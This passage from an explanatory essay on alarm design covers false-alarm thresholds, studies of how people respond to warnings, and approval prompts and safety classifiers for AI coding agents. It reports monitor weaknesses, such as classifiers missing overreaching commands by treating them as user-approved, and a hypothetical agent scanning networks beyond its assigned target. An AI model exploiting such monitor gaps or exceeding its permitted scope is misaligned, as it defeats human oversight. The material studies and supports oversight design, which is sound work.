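If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. After one warning, the probability that the warning is true is 3.5 per cent, so the supervisor should stop even though it is probably false. If she dismisses it, she will be right 96 or 97 times in 100, but dismissing it is still the worse decision. By the same rule, the captain at Mount Salak should have climbed even if he thought a database fault was far more likely than a mountain.

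The rule also shows when a warning should change the decision. Without a warning, the probability of a blockage is 0.2 per cent, which is below the threshold, so Ines lets the batch run. The warning raises it above the threshold. If a miss cost only ten times as much as a stop, the threshold would be 9 per cent, and she would need two independent warnings to justify a stop. If a miss cost 1,000 times as much, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, so she ought to stop before any warning arrived, and the plant shouldn't be running the process this way.

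Ines can usually take a third option and check the flow meter. This takes almost no effort and could prevent both a needless stop and an overheated reactor. It is the best choice if the reading is reliable and comes before the valve reaches its stop. If it would come too late, she should slow the feed first and check afterwards.

### Where to set the threshold

The designer can use the same costs to choose the monitor's threshold. The table below shows how the monitor would perform at four thresholds if scores for blocked and healthy batches follow bell curves of equal width and Ines stops at every warning. A needless stop costs 1 and a miss costs 100.

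| False alarms per 100 healthy batches | Blockages caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 50,000 batches | Warnings that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 9,980 | 1.0% | 10,180 |
| 5 | 90 | 2,495 | 3.5% | 3,495 |
| 2 | 81 | 998 | 7.5% | 2,898 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 50 | 46% | 5,750 |

Without a monitor, the plant would miss 100 blockages, at a total cost of 10,000. The most sensitive setting catches nearly every blockage but costs slightly more than having no monitor. The setting with the most believable warnings misses more than half of the blockages. The 2 per cent setting costs the least of the four, although more than nine in ten of its warnings are false.

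The best threshold is the score that is about five times as likely with a blockage as without one. Multiplying the 1-to-499 odds of a blockage by five gives roughly 1 to 100, the odds at which stopping becomes worthwhile.

This calculation leaves out the supervisor's behaviour. If Ines grew tired of the false alarms at the 5 per cent setting and dismissed half of all warnings unread, she would act on only 45 of the 100 blockages, and the total cost would rise from 3,495 to about 6,750. The right threshold therefore depends on whether false alarms make people stop responding.

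### Whether people stop responding

Joachim Meyer's 2004 analysis of how people ought to respond to alarms treats compliance and reliance as separate, according to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Compliance, or how readily people act on an alarm, should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance, or how far they relax while the system is silent, should depend on how often silence is right. False alarms should then reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and misses should reduce reliance without affecting compliance.

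Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge went out of range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

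People with the perfect alarm responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds on average, while those with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds. But the second group agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, compared with 96 per cent for the perfect alarm. They also accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. Each person in this group wrongly dismissed about three true alarms and wrongly obeyed about 11 false ones. The false alarms slowed them down, apparently because they checked the gauge before responding, but didn't make them ignore the alarm.

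False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm. Students who had false alarms did worse at the joystick task even before an alarm sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They also did worse at it than students who had no alarm. Misses had no measurable effect on how students responded to the alarms they did get. Each group had only about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

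Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 60 students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. The green cues were correct 90 per cent of the time in both groups. Students trusted them when 95 per cent of the red cues were right, but made no use of them when only 75 per cent were. So a designer who accepts false alarms because people can ignore them is probably underestimating the harm. Colcombe, in a dissertation on alerts for aircraft conflicts, also found that more false alarms worsened people's performance on their other tasks, and that alerts stating a likelihood did not make up for it.

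Field data from air traffic control show a different pattern. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come closer together than the rules allow. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not get too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

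The two results are less contradictory than they look, and a difference in how often the alarms were wrong can't explain them. In the group with many false alarms, 32 of 72 alarms were false, or 44 per cent, which is close to the controllers' 47. Several other differences could matter:

- **How much the alarm told people.** The gauge failed in half of the trials, so an alarm raised the probability of a failure only from 50 to 56 per cent. Two aircraft chosen at random are very unlikely to be in conflict, and an alert that raises this to 53 per cent is a strong one.
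- **What people already knew.** The students had to take their attention off the joystick to read the gauge. Watching the aircraft is a controller's main job, so a controller can often judge an alert immediately.
- **What the researchers could detect.** The students' delay was 1.3 seconds. Radar on long-distance routes updated an aircraft's position only about every ten seconds, so a delay of that size would not show up in the tracks.

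The second of these restricts what the field study can show about warnings that contradict the supervisor. A controller who turned one of the aircraft before the alert appeared already agrees with it. To find out whether false alerts cause trouble when the controller believes all is well, researchers would have to analyze those cases separately, as with the 200 conflicting warnings at Ines's plant.

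Five facilities are also a small sample, and they may not differ enough to reveal an effect. Other studies found much higher rates of unhelpful alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts were a nuisance, as were 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it may include some correct alerts that controllers ignored. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. The American result does not show that controllers in West Africa still treat a conflict alert as new information.

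### Drug alerts and sepsis warnings

Doctors who prescribe by computer get alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and they override most of them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found override rates between 49 and 96 per cent. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of those overrides to be appropriate, so a high override rate alone doesn't show that doctors are careless. A hospital that aimed for a low override rate would push doctors to follow many alerts that don't apply to their patients.

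One remedy is to interrupt people only for the most important alerts. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information on drug interactions. One showed every alert in the same way. The other sorted alerts into three tiers. It blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted the doctor for moderate ones and displayed a note for the rest. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of the alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10 per cent at the other.

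Doctors accepted 100 per cent of the most severe alerts at one hospital and 34 per cent at the other. The 100 per cent is little evidence that the alerts persuaded doctors, because they could not go ahead with those orders. The moderate alerts are a better test because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and the acceptance rates there were again 29 and 10 per cent. Differences between the hospitals' doctors and patients may explain some of that gap. A hospital that tiers its alerts by severity also has to assign the tiers correctly, because a serious interaction in the lowest tier appears only as a note that few people read.

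Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to detect than a bad drug combination, and early treatment matters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from the software company Epic on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of them. At the threshold used in the study, the model would have flagged 18 per cent of all stays and missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Its warnings were correct 12 per cent of the time.

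That predictive value is higher than the 3.5 per cent of Ines's monitor, but the warnings were much less informative. They raised the probability of sepsis only from 7 to 12 per cent, while a warning from Ines's monitor raises the probability of a blockage about seventeenfold. Predictive value depends heavily on how common the hazard is, so a buyer who uses it to compare two systems needs to know the base rate in each place.

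Adams and colleagues (2022) reported better results in *Nature Medicine* for another system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they got antibiotics, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This is encouraging, but the study compared fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without the system. Clinicians may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards or to the patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise. The study also differs from Wong's, which measured the accuracy of a score and not what doctors did with it.

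Both studies used data from before 2021, and Epic has since revised its model. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a randomised trial by Arabi and colleagues published in print in 2025, gives more recent evidence on outcomes. It covered about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals, where 45 wards switched on an alert at randomly chosen times. After adjustment, patients were 15 per cent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days once the alert was on. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, without machine learning. This result suggests that a basic warning can save lives if staff know how to respond, though better prediction may also help.

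### How many alarms one person can handle

A threshold that suits one alarm can still overwhelm a supervisor who has hundreds of them. Process industries therefore also limit the total. The two best-known documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Their targets are similar:

| Situation | Acceptable for one operator | Too many |
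|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, average | About one alarm every ten minutes, or 150 a day | More than two every ten minutes, or 300 a day |
| The first ten minutes after a major upset | Up to ten alarms | More than 100 |

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes at Three Mile Island, so its control room would have failed the second test. Before a fatal collision on the Washington Metro in 2009, the train control system was producing about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits, or roughly eight every ten minutes, shared among the dispatchers on duty. One of those circuits failed to detect a stopped train, and another train hit it.

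ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that a pump has started as planned belongs in a log. The usual advice is to give about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low, because a priority that most alarms share doesn't help the operator decide which to handle first. These figures come mostly from industrial experience rather than experiments, and staying within them doesn't make the alarms correct. At one alarm every ten minutes, Ines would still get about 50 in an eight-hour shift, and all of them could be about the warm river.

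The limits are especially hard to meet when people supervise AI agents. Suppose one supervisor oversees 1,200 agents, and a monitor as accurate as the cooling monitor checks each one every ten minutes. If 5 per cent of checks produce a false alarm, she gets 60 every ten minutes. To bring this down to about one, the designer would have to use the strictest setting in the earlier table, at which the monitor misses more than half of the hazards. Adjusting the threshold can't solve this, so the company needs a more accurate monitor or a second check that removes most false alarms before a person sees them.

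### Approval prompts from coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask the user's permission before they run a command. If this prompt appears before every command, it hardly counts as a warning, because it is just as likely to appear before a safe command as before a dangerous one. The user has to spot the dangerous commands unaided, among commands that are nearly all harmless.

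Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users aren't paying attention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of commands if 99 per cent were safe. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, which could mean that they read plans more carefully or that plans more often need changing.

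A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

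This kind of human review added almost nothing to what the classifier did alone. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so a system using both would have blocked 943 instead of 937, and 110 would still have passed.

The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and most people would probably take more care with their own. Anthropic also had a product to recommend, and it doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, which matters for interpreting the drop from 17 to 5 per cent. But even the early figure of 17 per cent is very low. Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine similarly learned to press a key to continue past its error messages.

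Many users have reduced the number of prompts themselves. About half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands through automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. A developer who adds prompts to make an agent safer may therefore lead users to switch them all off.

The classifier also has a threshold, and Anthropic has published figures from two stages of an earlier version. The first stage is fast and errs towards blocking. The second uses more careful reasoning to review whatever the first flags.

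| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), about 1 per cent of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with 17 per cent of those left after the second. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

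A false alarm from this classifier does little harm, because the agent usually just tries a safer way. As with the stopping rule, weaker evidence is enough to justify a stop when stopping does little harm. The agent turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because the person sees a request only when something unusual has happened, they have more reason to read it. For important production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

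OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may step outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works. When too many routine actions need review, *Auto-review* recommends fixing the sandbox's boundary first, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. An alarm engineer would likewise fix an alarm that goes off every time the river is warm, rather than teach operators to dismiss it.

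Amazon's security division has gone furthest in arguing against repeated human approval. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, an Amazon vice-president, says that people who approve agents' actions one after another start well, then do an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with nurses who stop responding to monitors after weeks of false alarms. Amazon instead limits what each agent may do and holds the person who deployed it responsible for the results.

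Brandwine offers an analogy rather than data, though Anthropic's test supports the same conclusion. Hembree (2026) notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also earns more if customers can run large numbers of agents without stopping for approval. Holding people responsible afterwards may make them more careful about what they allow an agent to do, but it does not stop a command that deletes a database, so the limits on the agent have to do that.

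Three months earlier, Amazon had itself required senior engineers to do extra reviews of changes made with AI, after a run of failures on its retail website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that the failures included four serious incidents in one week. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal page.

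This is compatible with Brandwine's argument, because he objects to rapid, repeated approvals, not to every human check. A senior engineer can properly review three changes a day, but a developer can't properly review 300 commands. AI tools also increase the number of changes, though, and without a limit on how many reach each reviewer, the senior engineer can gradually end up giving rapid, repeated approvals too.

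## Choosing what the warning says and when it appears

A supervisor who gets few enough warnings to read them all still has to judge each one. Designers can help by stating how likely the hazard is, showing evidence that is quick to check, or naming the belief that the warning contradicts. They can also choose whether the supervisor sees the system's view before or after giving her own. Researchers have tested all these measures, mostly on laypeople and mostly with advice rather than alarms, and no single measure works reliably. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments on reliance and counted seven studies in which a design measure made people's reliance on AI more appropriate, five in which it had a negative effect and six in which it had no explicit effect.

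### Stating how likely the hazard is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which also shows the operator how likely the hazard is.

For example, when the cooling monitor for reactor 2 is set to give a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy batches, Ines gets 2,585 warnings in 50,000 batches. Suppose the software labels a warning "blockage likely" if its score would also have passed the strictest setting, which gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of healthy batches, and "blockage possible" otherwise.

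| | Blockage | No blockage | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain alarm** | 90 | 2,495 | 3.5% |
| **"Blockage likely"** | 43 | 50 | 46% |
| **"Blockage possible"** | 47 | 2,445 | 1.9% |

The labels help only if Ines responds differently to each. For example, she might slow the feed at once when a blockage is likely, but read the flow meter first when it is only possible. If she would do the same thing in both cases, a plain alarm with a well-chosen threshold works just as well, because the labels don't make the monitor more accurate.

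Supervisors may also stop reading warnings with the weaker label, "possible", once they learn that these are nearly always false. Yet more than half of the blockages that the monitor catches would carry that label. If a missed blockage is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, even a 1.9 per cent chance of a blockage justifies stopping.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of decision support. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence next to their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004).

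The other five designs are hard to judge because the paper's account of them is inconsistent. According to the abstract, text explanations and charts of past performance improved decisions. But the results section reports only a borderline effect for the charts, and it describes visual explanations as helpful in one place and as having no significant effect in another. Each group also had only 18 people, so a significant result for one design and not for another wouldn't show that the first works better.

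Chen and colleagues' counts for all participants are more informative. When people had answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases, or 46 per cent. When they had answered wrongly and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases, or 42 per cent. Like the people who judged hotel reviews, they were about as ready to follow bad advice as good.

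*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) tested a related design with 33 radiologists. They checked chest X-rays for pneumonia, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Each radiologist judged two sets of nine images. In one set, an extra alert appeared when the AI was unusually sure or unusually unsure of its verdict. These alerts made no significant difference to how far the radiologists moved towards the correct answer.

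That result is weak evidence about plain alarms, because both sets showed the AI's confidence as a number and the researchers were testing the effect of adding a flag to that number. The images may also have been too easy, since on average the radiologists had already judged seven of the eight images with unusual confidence levels correctly on their own.

Radensky and colleagues had earlier shown mock-ups of the alerts to eight physicians, including four radiologists. One physician found the detailed version of the flag redundant: "Confidence of 97% said the same thing to me." But four of the eight said that a high-confidence flag was useful when they disagreed with the AI. It made them reconsider, and two of them talked about getting another opinion or looking at the patient's history and earlier images, which would let them check the flag before acting on it. Two physicians, including the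 one who wanted another opinion, also worried that the flag would push them towards the AI's answer.

Nor does stating a likelihood make up for frequent false alarms, as Colcombe found with aircraft conflict alerts.

### Showing evidence that is quick to check

Ines can use a likelihood to decide how seriously to take a message, but she needs evidence to find out whether that particular message is true. Many designers add an explanation of how the system reached its conclusion, but researchers have often found that this does not stop people from accepting wrong answers.

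Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people compare the effort of checking the AI's answer with the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to read it. An explanation should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

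Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, either as a highlighted path or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could discover the mistake by following it.

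The table shows how each change affected the acceptance of wrong exits. A positive coefficient means that people accepted fewer of them.

| Change | Size of maze | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
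| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The coefficients appear to be differences in log-odds; they are not percentage points. If so, the highlighted path cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a large maze almost sixfold, and a person who would otherwise have accepted half of the wrong exits would have accepted about 15 per cent. The interval for medium mazes includes both no effect and a large one, so it is unclear whether the highlighted path had an effect there.

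Written directions helped no more than having no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlighted path. In a small follow-up with large mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

For Ines, a message listing forty sensor readings would be like the written directions. A graph of the valve position next to the water flow would be more like the highlighted path, because she could see at a glance whether the two had risen together.

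The mazes were an unusually favourable case because the simulated explanations were always accurate and a path through a maze contains everything a person needs to judge the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that when people and AI were about equally good at a task, explanations appeared to increase reliance on wrong predictions as well as correct ones. They cite a study by Bansal and others in which even explanations written by people had this effect. An explanation can make any conclusion seem better supported, and it helps the reader find an error only if they can check it against something.

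### When the evidence points to the wrong place

Evidence that is easy to check can still mislead people about a correct warning. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), participants looked for a single faulty bar in images of chocolate moulds that each held 81 bars. Before every image, a simulated AI reported whether the chocolate was faulty. In half of the experiment, it also drew a red box around the supposed fault.

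The experiment had two versions, with 30 people in each. In the second, every fault was a small fracture that was hard to see.

| What the AI got right or wrong | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| It correctly reported a fault, and the box marked it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| It correctly reported a fault, but the box marked an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| It reported a fault when there was none | 9.5% | 6.7% |
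| It missed a fault, so no box appeared | 43.1% | 50.9% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically reliable, and those in the last two are not. With the boxes, errors across all images fell from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent, and people answered faster. They also dismissed false alarms a second sooner, without making more mistakes, because they could look inside the box and see an intact bar.

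They used the same method when the AI correctly reported a fault but marked the wrong place, which led them to dismiss correct warnings. Eye tracking supports this explanation. When the box was misplaced, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked directly at the real fault in 54 per cent of these images, instead of 75 per cent.

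A failed check proves more in the maze task than in the chocolate task. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the AI's route to that exit is wrong, and in this experiment the exit was wrong too. But if the chocolate bar in the red box is intact, one of the other 80 bars may still be faulty.

Suppose Ines's message reads "possible clogged strainer", and the technician opens the strainer and finds it clean. He may report that the warning was false, although a half-closed hand valve further along the pipe could be restricting the reactor's cooling water in the same way. The message should therefore name the hazard (too little cooling water) separately from the suspected cause (the strainer). It also helps to suggest a check on the hazard itself, such as reading the flow meter, which would reveal either problem, while opening the strainer would reveal only a clog. This advice is an inference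 from the chocolate experiment, which did not test different wordings.

### Naming what the supervisor probably believes

A message can be clear and easy to check without addressing Ines's reason for doubting it. She thinks the valve is open because the river is warm, and "possible blockage" gives her no reason to think a blockage might explain it better.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably give. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

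The researchers collected choices that laypeople made without AI help and used them to train a model to predict what people would probably answer. Another model, based on an expert's choices, supplied the right answer. The software found where the two answers differed, and a language model described the difference in a short text. For Natalie, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that the AI suggested pilates because it does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates and mentioned no alternative.

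The researchers measured both learning and decisions. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then another five alone.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct on the final questions, without help | Correct on the 14 questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 31% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Comparison with the likely human answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |
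| Comparison with the person's own answer, shown after they gave it | 43% | 57% | 59% |

Participants who saw the comparison with the likely human answer learned significantly more than those who saw an ordinary explanation, after adjusting for how well each person did at the start. But they didn't make better decisions while the AI was helping them, and they followed its mistakes as often as the other group did. The experiment supports naming the supervisor's likely belief in a warning as a way to teach, but not as a way to improve the next decision.

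This may be partly due to how the researchers simulated the AI's mistakes. When the AI suggested a wrong exercise, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually less popular, so even people who weighed the two carefully were choosing between bad options. With a false warning, however, the supervisor's own explanation is correct. If the river really is warm, a message that gives only reasons against the warm-river explanation will push Ines towards a needless stop.

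A fairer warning would also mention what supports the supervisor's view. Buçinca and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which a language model gave reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false. People who saw both sides relied less on the model's wrong verdicts.

The system also needs information about what the supervisor believes, and asking is the most direct way to get it. But participants who answered first and then saw a comparison with their own answer felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a comparison before answering. They also followed the AI's mistakes as often as everyone else, although earlier studies had found that people who answer first are better at resisting wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel that benefit.

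At the plant, the system could use the log instead, since Ines has already written "river warm" there. If there is no entry, it could use the reason supervisors most often give for dismissing this warning. A wrong guess could give the supervisor a harmless explanation that she hadn't thought of. This risk may be greater in a control room than in the study, where any of the seven exercises suited the fictional characters to some extent. People there who saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41 per cent on the final questions, compared with 47 per cent for those who saw a comparison with a predicted answer, and the difference was only marginally significant.

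### Showing the system's view before or after the supervisor's own

Another way to get people to think about a warning is to make it harder for them to respond automatically. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some of them, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates and tasted similar. The three designs were:

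- People first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

People accepted wrong suggestions significantly less often with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. But following the AI still led them to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

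The extra thinking didn't clearly make people better at telling good suggestions from bad. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions. In the year of 200 conflicting warnings, the plant's supervisors accepted 48 correct warnings and 20 wrong ones. Suppose a forcing design reduced both numbers by a quarter, to 36 and 15. The plant would avoid five needless stops but miss 12 more real hazards. It would be worse off unless a needless stop did more than 2.4 times as much harm as a missed hazard.

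The trade-off is different when the AI proposes an action that a person has to approve. A user who accepts a coding agent's command without thinking may let it delete a database, while one who wrongly refuses a harmless command usually loses only a little time. A measure that makes people less willing to approve commands therefore reduces the more harmful error. None of these experiments involved alarms or dangerous commands, so this distinction is an inference from the consequences of each error.

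Each of the three designs also needs changing before it can work with warnings. A supervisor who thinks all is well has no reason to press a button and ask for the system's view. The crew at Mount Salak had only 24 seconds in which they could still have climbed over the ridge, so a 30-second delay would have been too long. Asking for the supervisor's answer first makes more sense, but by the time a warning contradicts her, she has formed a view and the log may have recorded it. The order may not matter much for professionals, since it made no detectable difference to how well the radiologists in Agarwal's study read their X-rays.

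A forcing function could instead come when Ines is about to dismiss the warning. The system could ask her to type in the flow meter reading before the message closes. Reading the meter takes a few seconds, doesn't delay the warning and shows her whether her explanation is right. A button marked "I have checked" would be a poor substitute, because she could learn to press it without looking, as the operators of the Therac-25 did with the P key. She could make up a number, but the plant can compare her entry with the meter's record. This design is an inference too, and the plant would have to test whether it makes supervisors check more often or just resent the system.

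### Rewriting a poor warning

Suppose the monitor at Ines's plant displayed this message at 3.10:

> Anomalous activity, severity medium.

The word "anomalous" means only that something is unusual, and some readers may not take it as bad news. When Radensky and colleagues showed physicians an alert about an anomalous explanation, one thought the wording implied "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion". In fact, the alert meant that the AI was less reliable than usual. "Severity medium" is no clearer, because it could describe a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster.

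Here is a version that Ines could use:

> Reactor 2 may run out of cooling at about 3.50. Read flow meter F2 now. The cooling valve is 90 per cent open instead of the usual 60, and it has opened by 15 points in the past hour. The controller is opening the valve to keep the temperature steady, so a steady temperature does not mean that cooling is normal. The cause could be a warm river, as the 3.00 log entry suggests, or a restriction in the water line, such as a clogged strainer. If the flow is well above 40 cubic metres an hour, the river is probably warm. If it is 40 or less, too little water is getting through.

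The time is simply projected from the valve's rate of opening, which at 15 points an hour gives 40 minutes for the last 10 points. The estimate could easily be wrong, since weed may clog a strainer faster as it builds up. A careful designer would therefore use the earliest plausible time.

The parts of the message don't all have equally good support.

| Part of the message | Support |
|---|---|
| Observation: the valve is 90 per cent open and still opening | Inference. Ines can compare these figures with her display, which she can't do with "anomalous". |
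| Belief it contradicts: the steady temperature means that cooling is normal | Experiment, for learning only. Buçinca and colleagues found no improvement in the decisions people made with the AI's help. |
| Innocent explanation: the river is warm | Experiment on a related task. Reasons on both sides reduced reliance on wrong answers in fact-checking. |
| Check: read the flow meter | Experiments with mazes and chocolate moulds. Easy checks helped people catch wrong answers in large mazes, and the misplaced boxes showed the danger of checking only one possible cause. |
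| Time left: until about 3.50 | Inference. None of these experiments varied it, but Ines needs it to decide whether to read the meter before she slows the feed. |

None of the experiments tested a message with all of these parts, which together make it much longer. The length could be a problem for Ines, who is starting up reactor 1 and has a dozen other lines on her screen. Most of the physicians in Radensky's interviews found the detailed versions of the confidence alerts unnecessary. The rewritten message therefore starts with the hazard, the time and the check, so she can act on the first line and read the rest if she doubts it.

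The warning doesn't include a likelihood because the supervisor can learn more from the flow meter than from a figure such as "1 in 30". When there is no quick check, the likelihood may be the best information the system can provide.

If the software can read the flow meter itself, it should. It could then hold back many of the warnings that a warm river would cause, and include the flow reading in the rest. Ines should still be able to look at the meter directly, because the software might misread it. The designer should leave the check to the supervisor only when the software can't do it, for instance because the meter is an old dial on the pipe or because the answer depends on something only a person knows.

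The same structure works for AI agents. Suppose an agent in a hacking test starts scanning a company's internal network. The alert could state that the agent has scanned 60 addresses and that this contradicts the assumption that it is working only on its assigned target. It could add that scanning is a normal part of the test, then show the 60 addresses next to the list of permitted ones and mark any that aren't on the list. Like the path that turned blue after crossing a wall, the marks spare the supervisor from having to find the mismatch herself. The time left is harder to estimate for an agent than for a valve, and if it is unknown, the alert should state that.

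Writing a message in this form also exposes gaps in the system. If the designer can't name an observation that would distinguish the hazard from a harmless cause, the supervisor is unlikely to think of one at 3.10 in the morning. Sometimes a check exists but takes an hour when only 40 minutes remain. Better wording won't solve either problem, so the company has to decide in advance what should happen when the supervisor can't tell whether the warning is right.

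## Deciding what happens when the supervisor disagrees

Suppose Ines reads the rewritten message at 3.10, still thinks the river is warm, and finds that the flow meter has failed. Neither she nor the monitor can show which view is right before the cooling runs out. The plant's response rule then determines what happens to the batch. It sets who may overrule a warning, on what grounds, and the default if nobody decides.

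### Five rules and who pays for a false alarm

| Rule | If Ines disagrees with the warning | If nobody responds | Who pays for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
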